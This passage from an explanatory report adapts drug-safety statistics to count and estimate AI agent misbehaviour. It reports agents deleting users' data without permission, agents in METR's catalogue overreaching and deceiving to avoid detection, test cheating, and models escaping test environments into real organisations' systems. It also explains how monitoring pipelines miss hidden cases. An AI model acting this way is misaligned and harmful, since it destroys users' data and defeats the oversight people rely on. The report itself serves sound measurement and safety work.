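One incident, such as a deletion, can produce a support ticket, a complaint on social media and a monitor flag. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. To find duplicates, they looked for shared identifiers, sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A person reviewed every proposed match.

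A developer can find duplicate reports more easily if each report carries the identifier of the agent session, since two reports of the same deletion in the same session describe one event. Without the identifier, some duplicates will probably remain. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades, but Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues find that no method of detecting duplicates has become the standard. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, they recommend looking for leftover duplicates by eye when reading individual cases.

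The merged record should keep a link to each original report. Deleting the duplicates would lose the overlap between sources, which is useful later for estimating how many events nobody reported.

### Labelling behaviour and severity

Coding a report means assigning it to categories from a fixed list. The lists differ, and one incident can fit several categories. Among harms that involved no attacker, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that the most common causes were "wrong target" (23 incidents) and "unchecked authority" (21), followed by "goal overreach" (10) and "instruction disregard" (7). Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and nobody had to approve the command. That incident could plausibly fit three of these categories. The developer can allow several labels per record, but it should choose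 one main label by a written rule, or its totals will depend on who did the coding.

Severity is harder, partly because it can mean several things. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They run from staying within the task's bounds, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting people actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each case within its tier. It judges overreach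 by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases.

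These scores help show how close agents have come to escaping control, but they don't measure damage. An agent that wiped a customer's only database through a misunderstanding would not qualify for the catalogue. The developer in the example therefore needs separate fields for the harm that occurred, the harm that could plausibly have occurred, and whether the agent appeared to know it was breaking a rule.

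The catalogue also can't show which company's agents behave worst. METR took 21 cases from Anthropic's published assessments of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this difference may only reflect how much each company published. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where staff found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones they considered most interesting.

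Reports can also be sorted by whether harm happened or someone showed it to be possible. Kumar and colleagues contrast two cases. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database. In the other case, a demonstration showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The title of a paper about the demonstration calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues did not count it as realised harm because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

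### Checking that coders agree

If two people give the same report different labels, a pattern in the labels may only reflect who read which reports. The usual check is to have two people code the same reports without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, though. If both coders label 10% of tickets as deletions purely at random, they will still agree on 82% of tickets. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

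**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In Bouke's audit, a second person coded all 22 incidents blind. The two coders agreed on 86% of answers about whether several agents had coordinated (kappa 0.74), 77% about whether the agent stopped safely (0.62) and 55% about whether the task was feasible (0.33). In nearly all the disagreements about feasibility, one coder inferred an answer and the other wrote "unknown". Because of the disagreements about stopping, Bouke tightened the rule so that coders may write "no" only if the report states that the agent continued.

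The test is much weaker when the second coder can see the first coder's labels, because people tend to accept a reasonable label that is already there. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records this way, so they did not report an agreement score. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, one author checked 30 randomly chosen labels and agreed with every one. This is encouraging but not comparable to Bouke's blind test.

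Language models could do much of this work. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech, a research group, told TIME that patterns in the AI Incident Database are very difficult to see because it lacks a comprehensive structure. The group's tracker uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by type and severity of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of this sorting. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents.

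The human reviewers agreed with each other only modestly. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or beat the human scores on severity, general area of risk and cause. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score in all five classifications. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when asked repeatedly, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

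This test shows that models are worth trying, but it is too small to establish how well they perform. With ten incidents, changing one label moves a simple agreement score by ten percentage points. The researchers also refined the instructions on the same ten incidents used in the final comparison, though they plan to hold some incidents back next time. The comparison may also overstate the models' performance, because models were compared with labels corrected after discussion, while people were compared with another person's first attempt. On severity, a model that matches the human baseline of 0.31 is still unreliable.

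### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators receive reports of harm but often don't know how many people took each medicine, a problem familiar to AI developers. Without that number they can't calculate a rate, so they look for disproportionality, which means that a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs.

Suppose the invented developer applies the idea to its customer support tickets. Of 1,000 tickets about the new version, 40 concern unauthorised deletion, compared with 60 of the 6,000 tickets about older versions.

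| | Deletion tickets | Other tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 (*a*) | 960 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| Older versions | 60 (*c*) | 5,940 (*d*) | 6,000 |
| All versions | 100 | 6,900 | 7,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* divides one share by the other:

**PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 4% ÷ 1% = 4.0**

Deletion makes up four times as large a share of the tickets about the new version. The *reporting odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares, where the odds are the number of deletion tickets for each ticket about something else:

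**ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (40 × 5,940) ÷ (960 × 60) = 4.1**

The two measures are close whenever the event is a small part of all reports. To see how far chance could have moved the odds ratio, the developer calculates a 95% interval:

**ROR × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))**

This gives an interval of 2.7 to 6.2. The smallest count contributes most to the uncertainty, so collecting thousands more tickets about other problems would hardly narrow the interval.

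Another approach is to compare the observed count with an expected one. Deletions make up 100 of all 7,000 tickets, so if version made no difference, the new version's 1,000 tickets would include about 14.3 deletions. The observed 40 is 2.8 times as many. This is lower than the proportional ratio of 4.0 because the expected count uses tickets about every version, including the new one. The *information component* (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, here 1.5. An IC of zero means the two counts are equal, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

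### Small counts and many comparisons

These ratios become unreliable when there are few reports. If one customer reports that the new version emailed a stranger, and nobody has reported this about an older version, the proportional ratio can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. The expected count is 1/7, so the single report is seven times as many as expected, which is a higher ratio than the one for the 40 deletions.

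Shrinkage pulls such extreme values back towards "no difference". R Documentation's *ic {pvda}*, a manual page for drug-safety software, describes a common version that adds 0.5 to both counts:

**IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]**

The correction lowers the ratio from 7 to 2.3 for the single email, but only from 2.8 to 2.7 for the 40 deletions. The 95% interval for the email's IC runs from about −2.6 to 2.9, so that report is weak evidence of any difference. With this correction, one or two reports can never raise the lower end of the interval above zero, however unusual they are.

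Other methods estimate from the data how strongly to shrink. The Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker estimates how much the ratios typically vary across all combinations of drugs and reactions in a database, then adjusts each ratio accordingly. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, argue that analysts should report the strength of a signal and its uncertainty instead of a yes or no. They give the example of two drugs with an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. Both would count as signals, but the second estimate is much more precise.

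| Measure | Deletion tickets | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | 4.0, chi-square 53 | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| Reporting odds ratio | 4.1 (2.7 to 6.2) | Lower limit above 1, with at least 3 reports (some analysts require 5) |
| Information component, with shrinkage | 1.5 (1.0 to 1.9) | Lower limit above 0 |
| Gamma-Poisson Shrinker | Needs counts for all behaviours and versions | Lower limit of at least 2 |

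Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. The deletion tickets meet every threshold the developer can calculate from these figures. Cutroneo and colleagues list the thresholds, which are conventions, and analysts adjust the minimum number of reports to suit the database.

Checking many combinations will produce false alarms. If the developer compares 30 behaviours across ten versions, it makes 300 comparisons. Even if the versions were identical, seven or eight comparisons would probably have a 95% interval entirely above 1. Tan and colleagues describe methods that control the share of false alarms, but a developer with a few hundred comparisons could also read the reports behind each one.

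### Reading the cases

Someone still has to read the reports before drawing a conclusion. Cutroneo and colleagues call a high ratio a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and reserve the word "signal" for information that is likely enough to be right to justify checking. In drug safety, reviewers check whether the reaction is already known, whether the reports are good enough to assess, whether the cases resemble each other and whether the timing fits.

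The hypothetical developer would read all 40 tickets and check them against session logs, since some customers may have deleted the files themselves. If most of the genuine cases involve the same file tool, and the deletions started the day the developer updated it, the update is a strong lead. Engineers can then give the old and new versions the same tasks and see whether the deletions recur. Drug regulators can't rerun a patient's treatment under identical conditions, but developers can repeat a task this way and should do so.

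Researchers are often not this cautious. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published drug studies, which found that many overstated causal links, neglected biases or made unsupported recommendations.

### Why a signal is not a rate

The proportional ratio of 4.0 depends on how much else customers complain about, so it does not mean that the new version deletes files four times as often. The tickets contain no count of agent sessions, which would be needed to calculate how often deletions happen. If the developer fixed half of the new version's other faults, leaving 480 other tickets and the same 40 deletions, the ratio would rise from 4.0 to 7.7 even though the product had improved and deletions were no more frequent.

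A low ratio also doesn't prove that a new version is safe. If the version failed twice as often in every way, each type of failure would keep its share of the tickets, and every ratio would stay near 1.

Cutroneo and colleagues cite comparisons that found only weak to moderate correlations between disproportionality measures and risk estimates from clinical trials and other studies. They accept using the measures to decide what to investigate first when no better data exist, provided that analysts have dealt with the relevant biases. The developer needs exposure and detection rates to learn how often deletion happens.

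### What publicity does to the ratio

Suppose a newspaper reports that the new version deletes files, and 40 more customers submit tickets about deletions they would otherwise have ignored. The agent's behaviour hasn't changed, but there are now 80 deletion tickets among 1,040, and the proportional ratio rises from 4.0 to 7.7.

The interval for the odds ratio is now 5.9 to 11.6, which is narrower relative to the estimate because there are more tickets. The interval accounts only for chance and not for stimulated reporting, which can therefore make a misleading result look more certain.

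Publicity about agents in general distorts the ratio less. If deletion tickets had also doubled for the older versions, the ratio would be 3.9, almost unchanged. In practice, publicity can spread unevenly. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown increased for other statins too. A story about one company's agents could likewise prompt complaints about a competitor's.

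Cutroneo and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio over time to see whether it jumped after the news. They also note that recent studies found that publicity affects signal detection less than people once thought. The developer can also check the 40 new tickets in its own records. If many describe deletions from before the story, or customers mention having read it, publicity is the likely explanation.

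### How one problem hides another

A heavily reported problem can also hide a different one in the statistics, an effect drug-safety researchers call masking. If a fault in the new version locked customers out and 3,000 of them filed tickets, the same 40 deletions would be among 4,000 tickets. Their share would fall to 1%, and the proportional ratio would drop from 4.0 to 1.0. Removing the login tickets would bring the signal back.

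Masking can also come from the comparison group. If an older version had a notorious deletion bug, its tickets would raise the baseline share of deletion reports, and the new version would look fine by comparison. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured how large this effect can be in American reports of bone death. It used 34 control drugs, which should have had odds ratios near 1. Their median odds ratio was 0.16, because a few other drugs accounted for so many of the reports. Removing reports about two groups of those other drugs raised the median to 0.38, and removing a third group raised it to 0.44.

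That may be an extreme case. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But a developer's ticket collection is much smaller, and the behaviours that most worry the developer are often rare. Repeating the calculation without the largest category of complaints takes little effort.

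### What transfers badly to AI

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI misbehaviour reports. The closest work is by Abraham and colleagues, who treat incident counts as a noisy signal and try to infer which phase a type of incident is in, such as growth. Other studies describe reports about medical devices. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses, but nobody can derive a reliable rate of harm from these reports.

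Patterns are hard to find partly because models change so quickly. A drug stays the same for decades while reports accumulate, but a developer may replace a model version before it has enough tickets to pass a threshold. New versions may also attract different users and harder tasks. Doctors often give newer drugs to sicker patients, which can make the drugs look dangerous, and a developer might similarly reserve its newest agent for jobs requiring wide permissions. To account for these differences, the developer can repeat the comparison using only tickets about similar tasks, and compare each version's first month with the first month of earlier ones. Cutroneo and colleagues advise starting with all the data, since narrow comparisons can hide real signals.

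A more basic obstacle is the lack of a shared vocabulary. Drug regulators have a common medical dictionary, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* could sort its reports using 27 top-level problem categories that regulators had already agreed on, so medical AI may be the easiest place to try these methods first. General-purpose AI has no accepted list of categories. If the invented developer introduced the label "unauthorised deletion" when it launched the new version, similar tickets about older versions might still be filed under "file problem", and the new label would raise the ratio. Recoding old and new tickets with the same rules would fix this.

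A single problem can also cause many AI reports. The formulas assume that reports are independent, but copies of a model share the same flaws, and agents can influence each other. In the largest case Bouke audited, about 700 agents took part in one intrusion. Suppose that 30 of the 40 deletion tickets came from a single customer whose faulty script kept giving agents the wrong folder. All 30 losses belong in a count of harm, but as evidence about the new version they are closer to one event. Counting them as one leaves 11 deletions among 971 tickets and a proportional ratio of 1.1.

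Machine learning may eventually do better than these formulas. *Comparative effectiveness of artificial intelligence and machine learning methods*, a conference abstract by Duru, Ezeja and colleagues, reports that machine learning outperformed traditional disproportionality analysis in nine of 12 drug-safety studies. Researchers in those studies could check their results against lists of known drug reactions. AI developers have no comparable list of confirmed failures and would have to build one from their own investigations.

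### When there are too many reports

Even with good records and statistics, there are more leads than staff can follow. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca simulated an organisation with this problem in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025). Each month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced testing events and five from experts. After a three-month observation period, it could handle about half of the incoming work.

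Each report had one value for potential damage and another for accessibility, meaning how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The priority score was log(1 + accessibility × damage), so a report needed much higher accessibility, damage or both to score much higher than another. Cebrian and colleagues ran each of four policies 100 times.

| Policy | Which reports staff handled | Average potential damage per handled report | What it neglected |
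|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The oldest | 181 | Complex and long-term risks, while the backlog grew |
| Random | A random selection | 205 | Severe risks, which got no preference |
| Priority-based | Those with the highest scores | 559 | Everyday problems reported by users |
| Diversity-prioritised | High scores, spread across types of risk | 458 | Some of the most severe reports, and still many from users |

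Ranking by priority roughly tripled the average damage that staff addressed, but each report took more work. The damage figures have no real-world unit and are useful only for comparing the policies.

Cebrian and colleagues then let reporters respond to how the organisation treated them. Experts, whose reports got attention, sent more, while users and crowdsourced testers lost interest. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with content moderation and user experience returned. The organisation would have received fewer and fewer reports about the problems it was neglecting.

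The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues assumed that the problems in expert reports are typically much more damaging, so the simulation can't show that experts find worse problems. They also assumed that ordinary users never report security or alignment failures, which makes ignoring users' reports look safer than it is. The researchers repeated the comparison with about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, and priority ranking again dealt with high-scoring cases first. But they derived the potential damage from an automated toxicity score, so the comparison tested how the policies sort cases, not whether the highest-scoring cases were the most dangerous.

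Anthropic's monitoring pipeline dropped the two mass deletions of computing jobs, probably because it was similarly focused on the worst dangers. A fixed ranking can only prioritise dangers that its designers thought of.

A developer could avoid relying on one ranking by choosing reports in several ways. If staff can read 100 reports a week, they might take 70 by priority, 20 at random from the rest, and ten that fit no existing category. The random sample helps check whether the ranking is missing serious reports. If 2% of the low-priority reports were serious, the random sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one within three weeks.

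## Estimating how often a behaviour really happens

Disproportionality shows a developer where to look, but not how often a behaviour happens. For that the developer needs a rate, which it can get by turning the four-factor identity around:

**true rate = reports ÷ (exposure × detection rate)**

The developer already has the reports and can measure exposure once it has chosen a unit. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on events that nobody recorded.

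### Choosing a unit of exposure

A developer can measure use in sessions, in actions (single commands or edits) or in hours of running time. Suppose the invented developer's agents delete data without permission in 6 of every 100,000 sessions, and the next version does so in 12. The next version also takes on longer jobs. Its average session has 60 actions instead of 20 and lasts 30 minutes instead of 15.

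| Unit | Current version | Next version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions per 100,000 sessions | 6 | 12 | Doubled |
| Deletions per million actions | 3 | 2 | Fell by a third |
| Deletions per 10,000 hours | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |

All three rows are correct. A customer deciding whether to hand over a job needs the rate per session, because one job is one session. An engineer checking whether the new version is more likely to delete at each step should use the rate per action. The rate per hour helps in deciding how many people should watch running agents. A developer should choose its unit before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the most flattering one, and should publish the totals for the other units too.

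Leaving out sessions in which deletion was impossible also raises the estimated rate. If agents had permission to delete anything in only a fifth of their sessions, the current version's rate in those sessions is 30 per 100,000, compared with 6 per 100,000 across all sessions. Giving agents that permission in every session could then multiply deletions by five without any change in the model.

The numerator needs a definition too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which a model got into real organisations' systems. These involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The rate per 100,000 runs is therefore 2.1 if we count incidents and 4.3 if we count affected runs. Anthropic reports that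 the affected runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so it would make little sense to compare either figure with a rate for sessions of a few minutes.

### Dividing by miles

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which outsiders can calculate a rate. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media.

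The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the regulator received up to 22 collision reports. The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, so news coverage gave almost no indication of when collisions were becoming more or less common. Allowing for slow coverage raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each series separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

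Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, but the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents people saw. That seems the more likely explanation, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have changed.

Most AI products have no measure of use equivalent to mileage. In their work on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used software bookmarks as a substitute, halving each bookmark's weight every two years. Adjusted for bookmarks and media attention, deepfake incidents shifted to a higher level in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The shift remained when they reduced the weights faster. But a bookmark shows only that somebody was interested in a tool, not how many deepfakes they made with it.

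### Dividing by an index of usage

Insurers want a figure for AI like deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build one from public data. Their incident index averages four series: entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index averages user numbers for two chatbots, daily messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access, which gets double weight. They scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023 where data for that year existed.

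By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Other pairings of incident and usage indices gave different results.

| Incidents | Usage | Ratio in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | 19.6% of its 2023 level |
| AI Incident Database entries | Business spending on models | 8.7% of its 2023 level |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 12.1% of its 2023 level |
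| OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports | Daily ChatGPT messages | 87.5% of its 2024 level |

The combined ratio fell by more than half each year on average, while the ratio in the last row fell by an eighth. The choice of denominator doesn't explain the whole gap, because the last row covers only one year and a different kind of incident. Spending grew 25-fold in two years, partly because businesses moved from trying out models to relying on them. A dollar also doesn't buy a fixed amount of use.

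Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell clearly in 44 of 45 versions. So no single series is responsible for the result, but this test can't detect a bias that several series share. Without a detection rate, the ratio tracks the true rate multiplied by the share of incidents that become public. An 80% drop in that share would have lowered the ratio just as much, even if the models had not improved.

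Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AI Incident Database has grown as AI failures have become less newsworthy. Company disclosures have the opposite bias, because a company that invests in detection bans more accounts. Trout and colleagues call the incident index's validity weak and note that it covers only three years. The index is reasonable evidence that public incidents have grown more slowly than use, but poor evidence of how often an agent misbehaves.

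### Estimating the events nobody saw

A developer can make a better estimate because it can compare two sources that cover the same sessions. A method called capture–recapture uses the overlap between the sources to estimate how many events both missed. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking a catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

In the invented example, staff reported 24 unauthorised deletions in the quarter. An automated monitor flagged 90 that a person then confirmed in the logs, and 18 of those were also among the staff reports. Call the true number of deletions *N*. Staff reported 24 out of *N*. They also reported 18 of the 90 that the monitor found. If the monitor's findings are a fair sample of all deletions as far as staff are concerned, those two shares should be about equal:

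**18 ÷ 90 = 24 ÷ N, so N = 24 × 90 ÷ 18 = 120**

| | Monitor flagged it | Monitor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reported it | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Staff did not report it | 72 | 24 (estimated) | 96 |
| Total | 90 | 30 | 120 |

The developer has seen 18 + 6 + 72 = 96 deletions and estimates that it missed another 24. The estimated total is 120 deletions in 2,000,000 sessions, or 6 per 100,000, which is five times the rate calculated from the staff reports alone.

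The same table gives each source's detection rate. Staff reported 18 of the 90 deletions the monitor found, or 20%. The monitor found 18 of the 24 deletions staff reported, or 75%.

The developer can find out why staff report so few deletions by asking the owners of the 72 folders whose deletion only the monitor caught whether they had noticed the loss. If 32 of them had noticed and kept quiet, staff noticed 50 of the 90 deletions (56%) and reported 18 of those 50 (36%). A simpler reporting form would help raise the share of noticed deletions that staff report, but wouldn't help them notice more.

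When the overlap is small, the simple formula tends to come out too high, and with no overlap at all it requires dividing by zero. Chapman's version adds one to each count:

**N = (24 + 1) × (90 + 1) ÷ (18 + 1) − 1 = 119**

Its variance comes from the same counts, including the 6 deletions that only staff found and the 72 that only the monitor found:

**variance = (25 × 91 × 6 × 72) ÷ (19² × 20) = 136**

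The square root of 136 is 11.7, and 1.96 times that is about 23, so the 95% interval runs from about 96 to 142 deletions. The lower end adds no information, since the developer has already seen 96.

Mistakes in the records can change the estimate more than chance does. If the developer missed three of the 18 matches because the reports lacked session identifiers, the overlap would be 15 and the estimate 144. If it used raw flags instead of confirmed ones, and half of 180 flags were false alarms, the estimate would be 240. Both sources also have to cover the same sessions. If the monitor did not run on some teams' agents, staff reports from those teams would be mistaken for cases the monitor missed.

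### When both sources notice the same cases

The weakest assumption is that staff report the deletions the monitor finds about as often as the ones it misses. Staff and the monitor may both catch the obvious deletions and miss the hidden ones. Their findings would then overlap more than they would if they caught deletions independently, and the estimate would be too low.

Suppose that 216 deletions really took place, 60 of them obvious and 156 hidden. These figures would produce exactly the counts the developer has:

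| | Real deletions | Staff reported | Monitor flagged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 20 | 51 | 17 |
| Hidden | 156 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| All | 216 | 24 | 90 | 18 |

Within each row the two sources are independent, and the formula gives the right answer: 20 × 51 ÷ 17 = 60, and 4 × 39 ÷ 1 = 156. Adding the rows together before applying the formula gives 120, a little over half the true total of 216. The developer should therefore try the calculation separately for large and small deletions, or for different tools. This may not work well for hidden deletions, because the estimate of 156 rests on a single match, and one more match would have halved it.

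Another option is to calculate how wrong the answer could be. The number of unseen deletions equals 24 multiplied by an odds ratio, which measures how much higher the odds of a staff report are for deletions that the monitor flagged than for those it missed:

**N = 96 + 24 × odds ratio**

An odds ratio of 1 means the sources are independent and gives an estimate of 120. A ratio of 2 gives 144, and a ratio of 5 gives the 216 in the table. The developer can't learn the ratio from these two sources, but it can use a third, such as restored backups, to check whether the monitor still catches about 75% of the deletions found there. If the backups reveal ten deletions and the monitor flagged only three of them, the estimate of 120 is probably much too low.

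The estimate can also be too high if staff don't bother to report a deletion once they know the monitor has flagged it, because this shrinks the overlap. If they file reports because they saw the monitor's alert, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. A field for what prompted the report lets the developer set aside reports prompted by an alert. The estimate will still leave out any type of deletion that every source misses, however many sources there are.

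### A monitor that catches everything staff report

In March 2026 OpenAI said that the monitor on its internal coding agents had flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as behaviour they had not reported. By then it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

This means that someone reading only the monitor's flags would have seen every problem employees had raised, plus some they had missed. More reports allow a more precise estimate of the monitor's detection rate. If a monitor catches ten out of ten reported problems, the lower end of the 95% interval for its detection rate is 69%, compared with 96% if it catches 100 out of 100.

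A monitor can flag every deletion that staff report and still miss most deletions. Suppose the invented developer's monitor caught all 60 obvious deletions and 30 of 300 hidden ones, and staff reported 24 deletions, all of them obvious. The monitor would have flagged all 24, so the capture–recapture formula would estimate 24 × 90 ÷ 24 = 90 deletions, which is the number the monitor found, as it always is when the overlap is complete. The actual total would be 360, and 270 of those would be missing from both records.

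Employees report what they can recognise as wrong, so their reports are an easy test for a monitor. A harder test needs cases that nobody would notice by chance. The comparison also covers coding inside OpenAI, where staff know the tools well, so it doesn't show how a monitor would perform on customers' work.

### What it means to have seen nothing

OpenAI also said in March that it had not found a real case of sabotage by its agents. Developers often say this about the behaviours that worry them most. Finding no cases rules out a high rate, though the true rate may still be above zero.

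Suppose the invented developer has never seen an agent delete a customer's files together with the backups. If this happens at a rate *r* per session, and the developer detects a share *q* of cases, it should expect to detect *r* × *q* × exposure of them. For rare, independent events, the chance of detecting none at all is:

**e^(−r × q × exposure)**

That chance drops to 5% when the expected number of detections is about 3. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one detection by now, which gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

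**r is at most about 3 ÷ (exposure × detection rate)**

With no cases in 2,000,000 sessions and a detection rate of 75%, the bound is 3 ÷ 1,500,000, or 2 per million sessions. If customers then run 40 million sessions, the developer could expect up to 80 cases, even though it has found none so far. Halving the detection rate would double the bound.

| Detection rate | Highest plausible rate per million sessions | Expected cases in 40 million sessions at that rate |
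|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 60 |
| 75% | 2 | 80 |
| 53% | 2.8 | 113 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 300 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

The table includes the 53% row because the developer's 75% figure comes from only 24 staff reports, and the 95% interval for 18 out of 24 runs from 53% to 90%. Those reports were also of ordinary deletions. The developer would be guessing that the monitor does as well when files and backups are lost together, and should say so next to the bound.

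A single sighting raises the bound only from 2 to 3.2 per million, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. It also rules out the possibility that the behaviour never happens.

By the same arithmetic, ordinary pre-release testing can rule out little. If 10,000 test sessions produce no cases, the upper bound on the rate is 3 in 10,000 even with perfect detection, or up to 12,000 cases in 40 million sessions. These bounds also assume that later sessions resemble the earlier ones. Customers with more unusual tasks or wider permissions could produce a rate above any bound calculated from internal use.

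The last row of the table has a real example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that safety classifiers did not run on those chats for eleven months. Even with that much exposure, the lack of alerts can't put any limit on how often contractors or the model crossed a line, because a classifier that isn't running detects nothing. To get a bound, somebody would have to search the saved chats and know how reliably the search finds violations.

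### Measuring detection with planted cases

The most direct way to measure a monitor's detection rate is to plant a known number of cases and count how many it flags. Before its April 2026 update, Anthropic took five transcripts that people had written in a red-teaming exercise and inserted them into a day's traffic. The second stage of its monitoring pipeline surfaced four of them.

Four out of five is 80%, but five cases is a tiny sample. The exact 95% interval, which comes from the binomial distribution, runs from 28% to 99%. If a pipeline like this surfaced ten real cases in a month, there might have been 10 or there might have been 35. More planted cases narrow the range:

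| Planted cases surfaced | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A hundred planted transcripts would cost little compared with running the monitor, though somebody has to make them realistic. They also take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who learn to spot them will do better on the test than on real cases.

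The result applies only to the kind of case that was planted. The two real mass deletions of computing jobs serve as a second test, and the pipeline flagged both but surfaced neither. Two cases are also too few to establish a rate, since the confidence interval runs from 0% to 84%. But a developer interested in deletions should plant deletions rather than rely on a figure from a different type of misbehaviour.

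To estimate how often a behaviour really happens, a developer also needs the detection rate of the whole pipeline. Anthropic planted cases to test one of its two monitors, but only at the second stage. It had not run a similar test on the other monitor, and it regularly updated the second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases they then missed. If a monitor covers 90% of sessions, its first stage flags 90% of the bad ones it covers, and its second stage passes on 80% of those, the pipeline surfaces about 65% of all bad sessions. This calculation assumes that each stage's misses are unrelated, so it is safer to plant cases at the very start and count how many reach a person.

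Past incidents can also serve as test cases. Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring, which reviews logs after the fact, on the three incidents it had disclosed in July and found that it would have flagged two. With only three cases, the confidence interval for the detection rate is 9% to 99%. Known incidents also tend to be easier to detect than unknown ones, because somebody has already found them.

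### What Anthropic's transcript scans found

Anthropic's search for such incidents shows how a gap in coverage can make a count inaccurate. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, and by July 24 it had found the three incidents among the 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that this incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

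By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and they had not detected anything either. The victims' reports, which might have served as a second source, contained no cases.

Before July there was little systematic checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Sampling works well for common behaviour but often misses rare events. If four transcripts contain incidents, a developer that reviews a random 10% of all its transcripts has about a 66% chance of missing all four, even if it never misreads a transcript.

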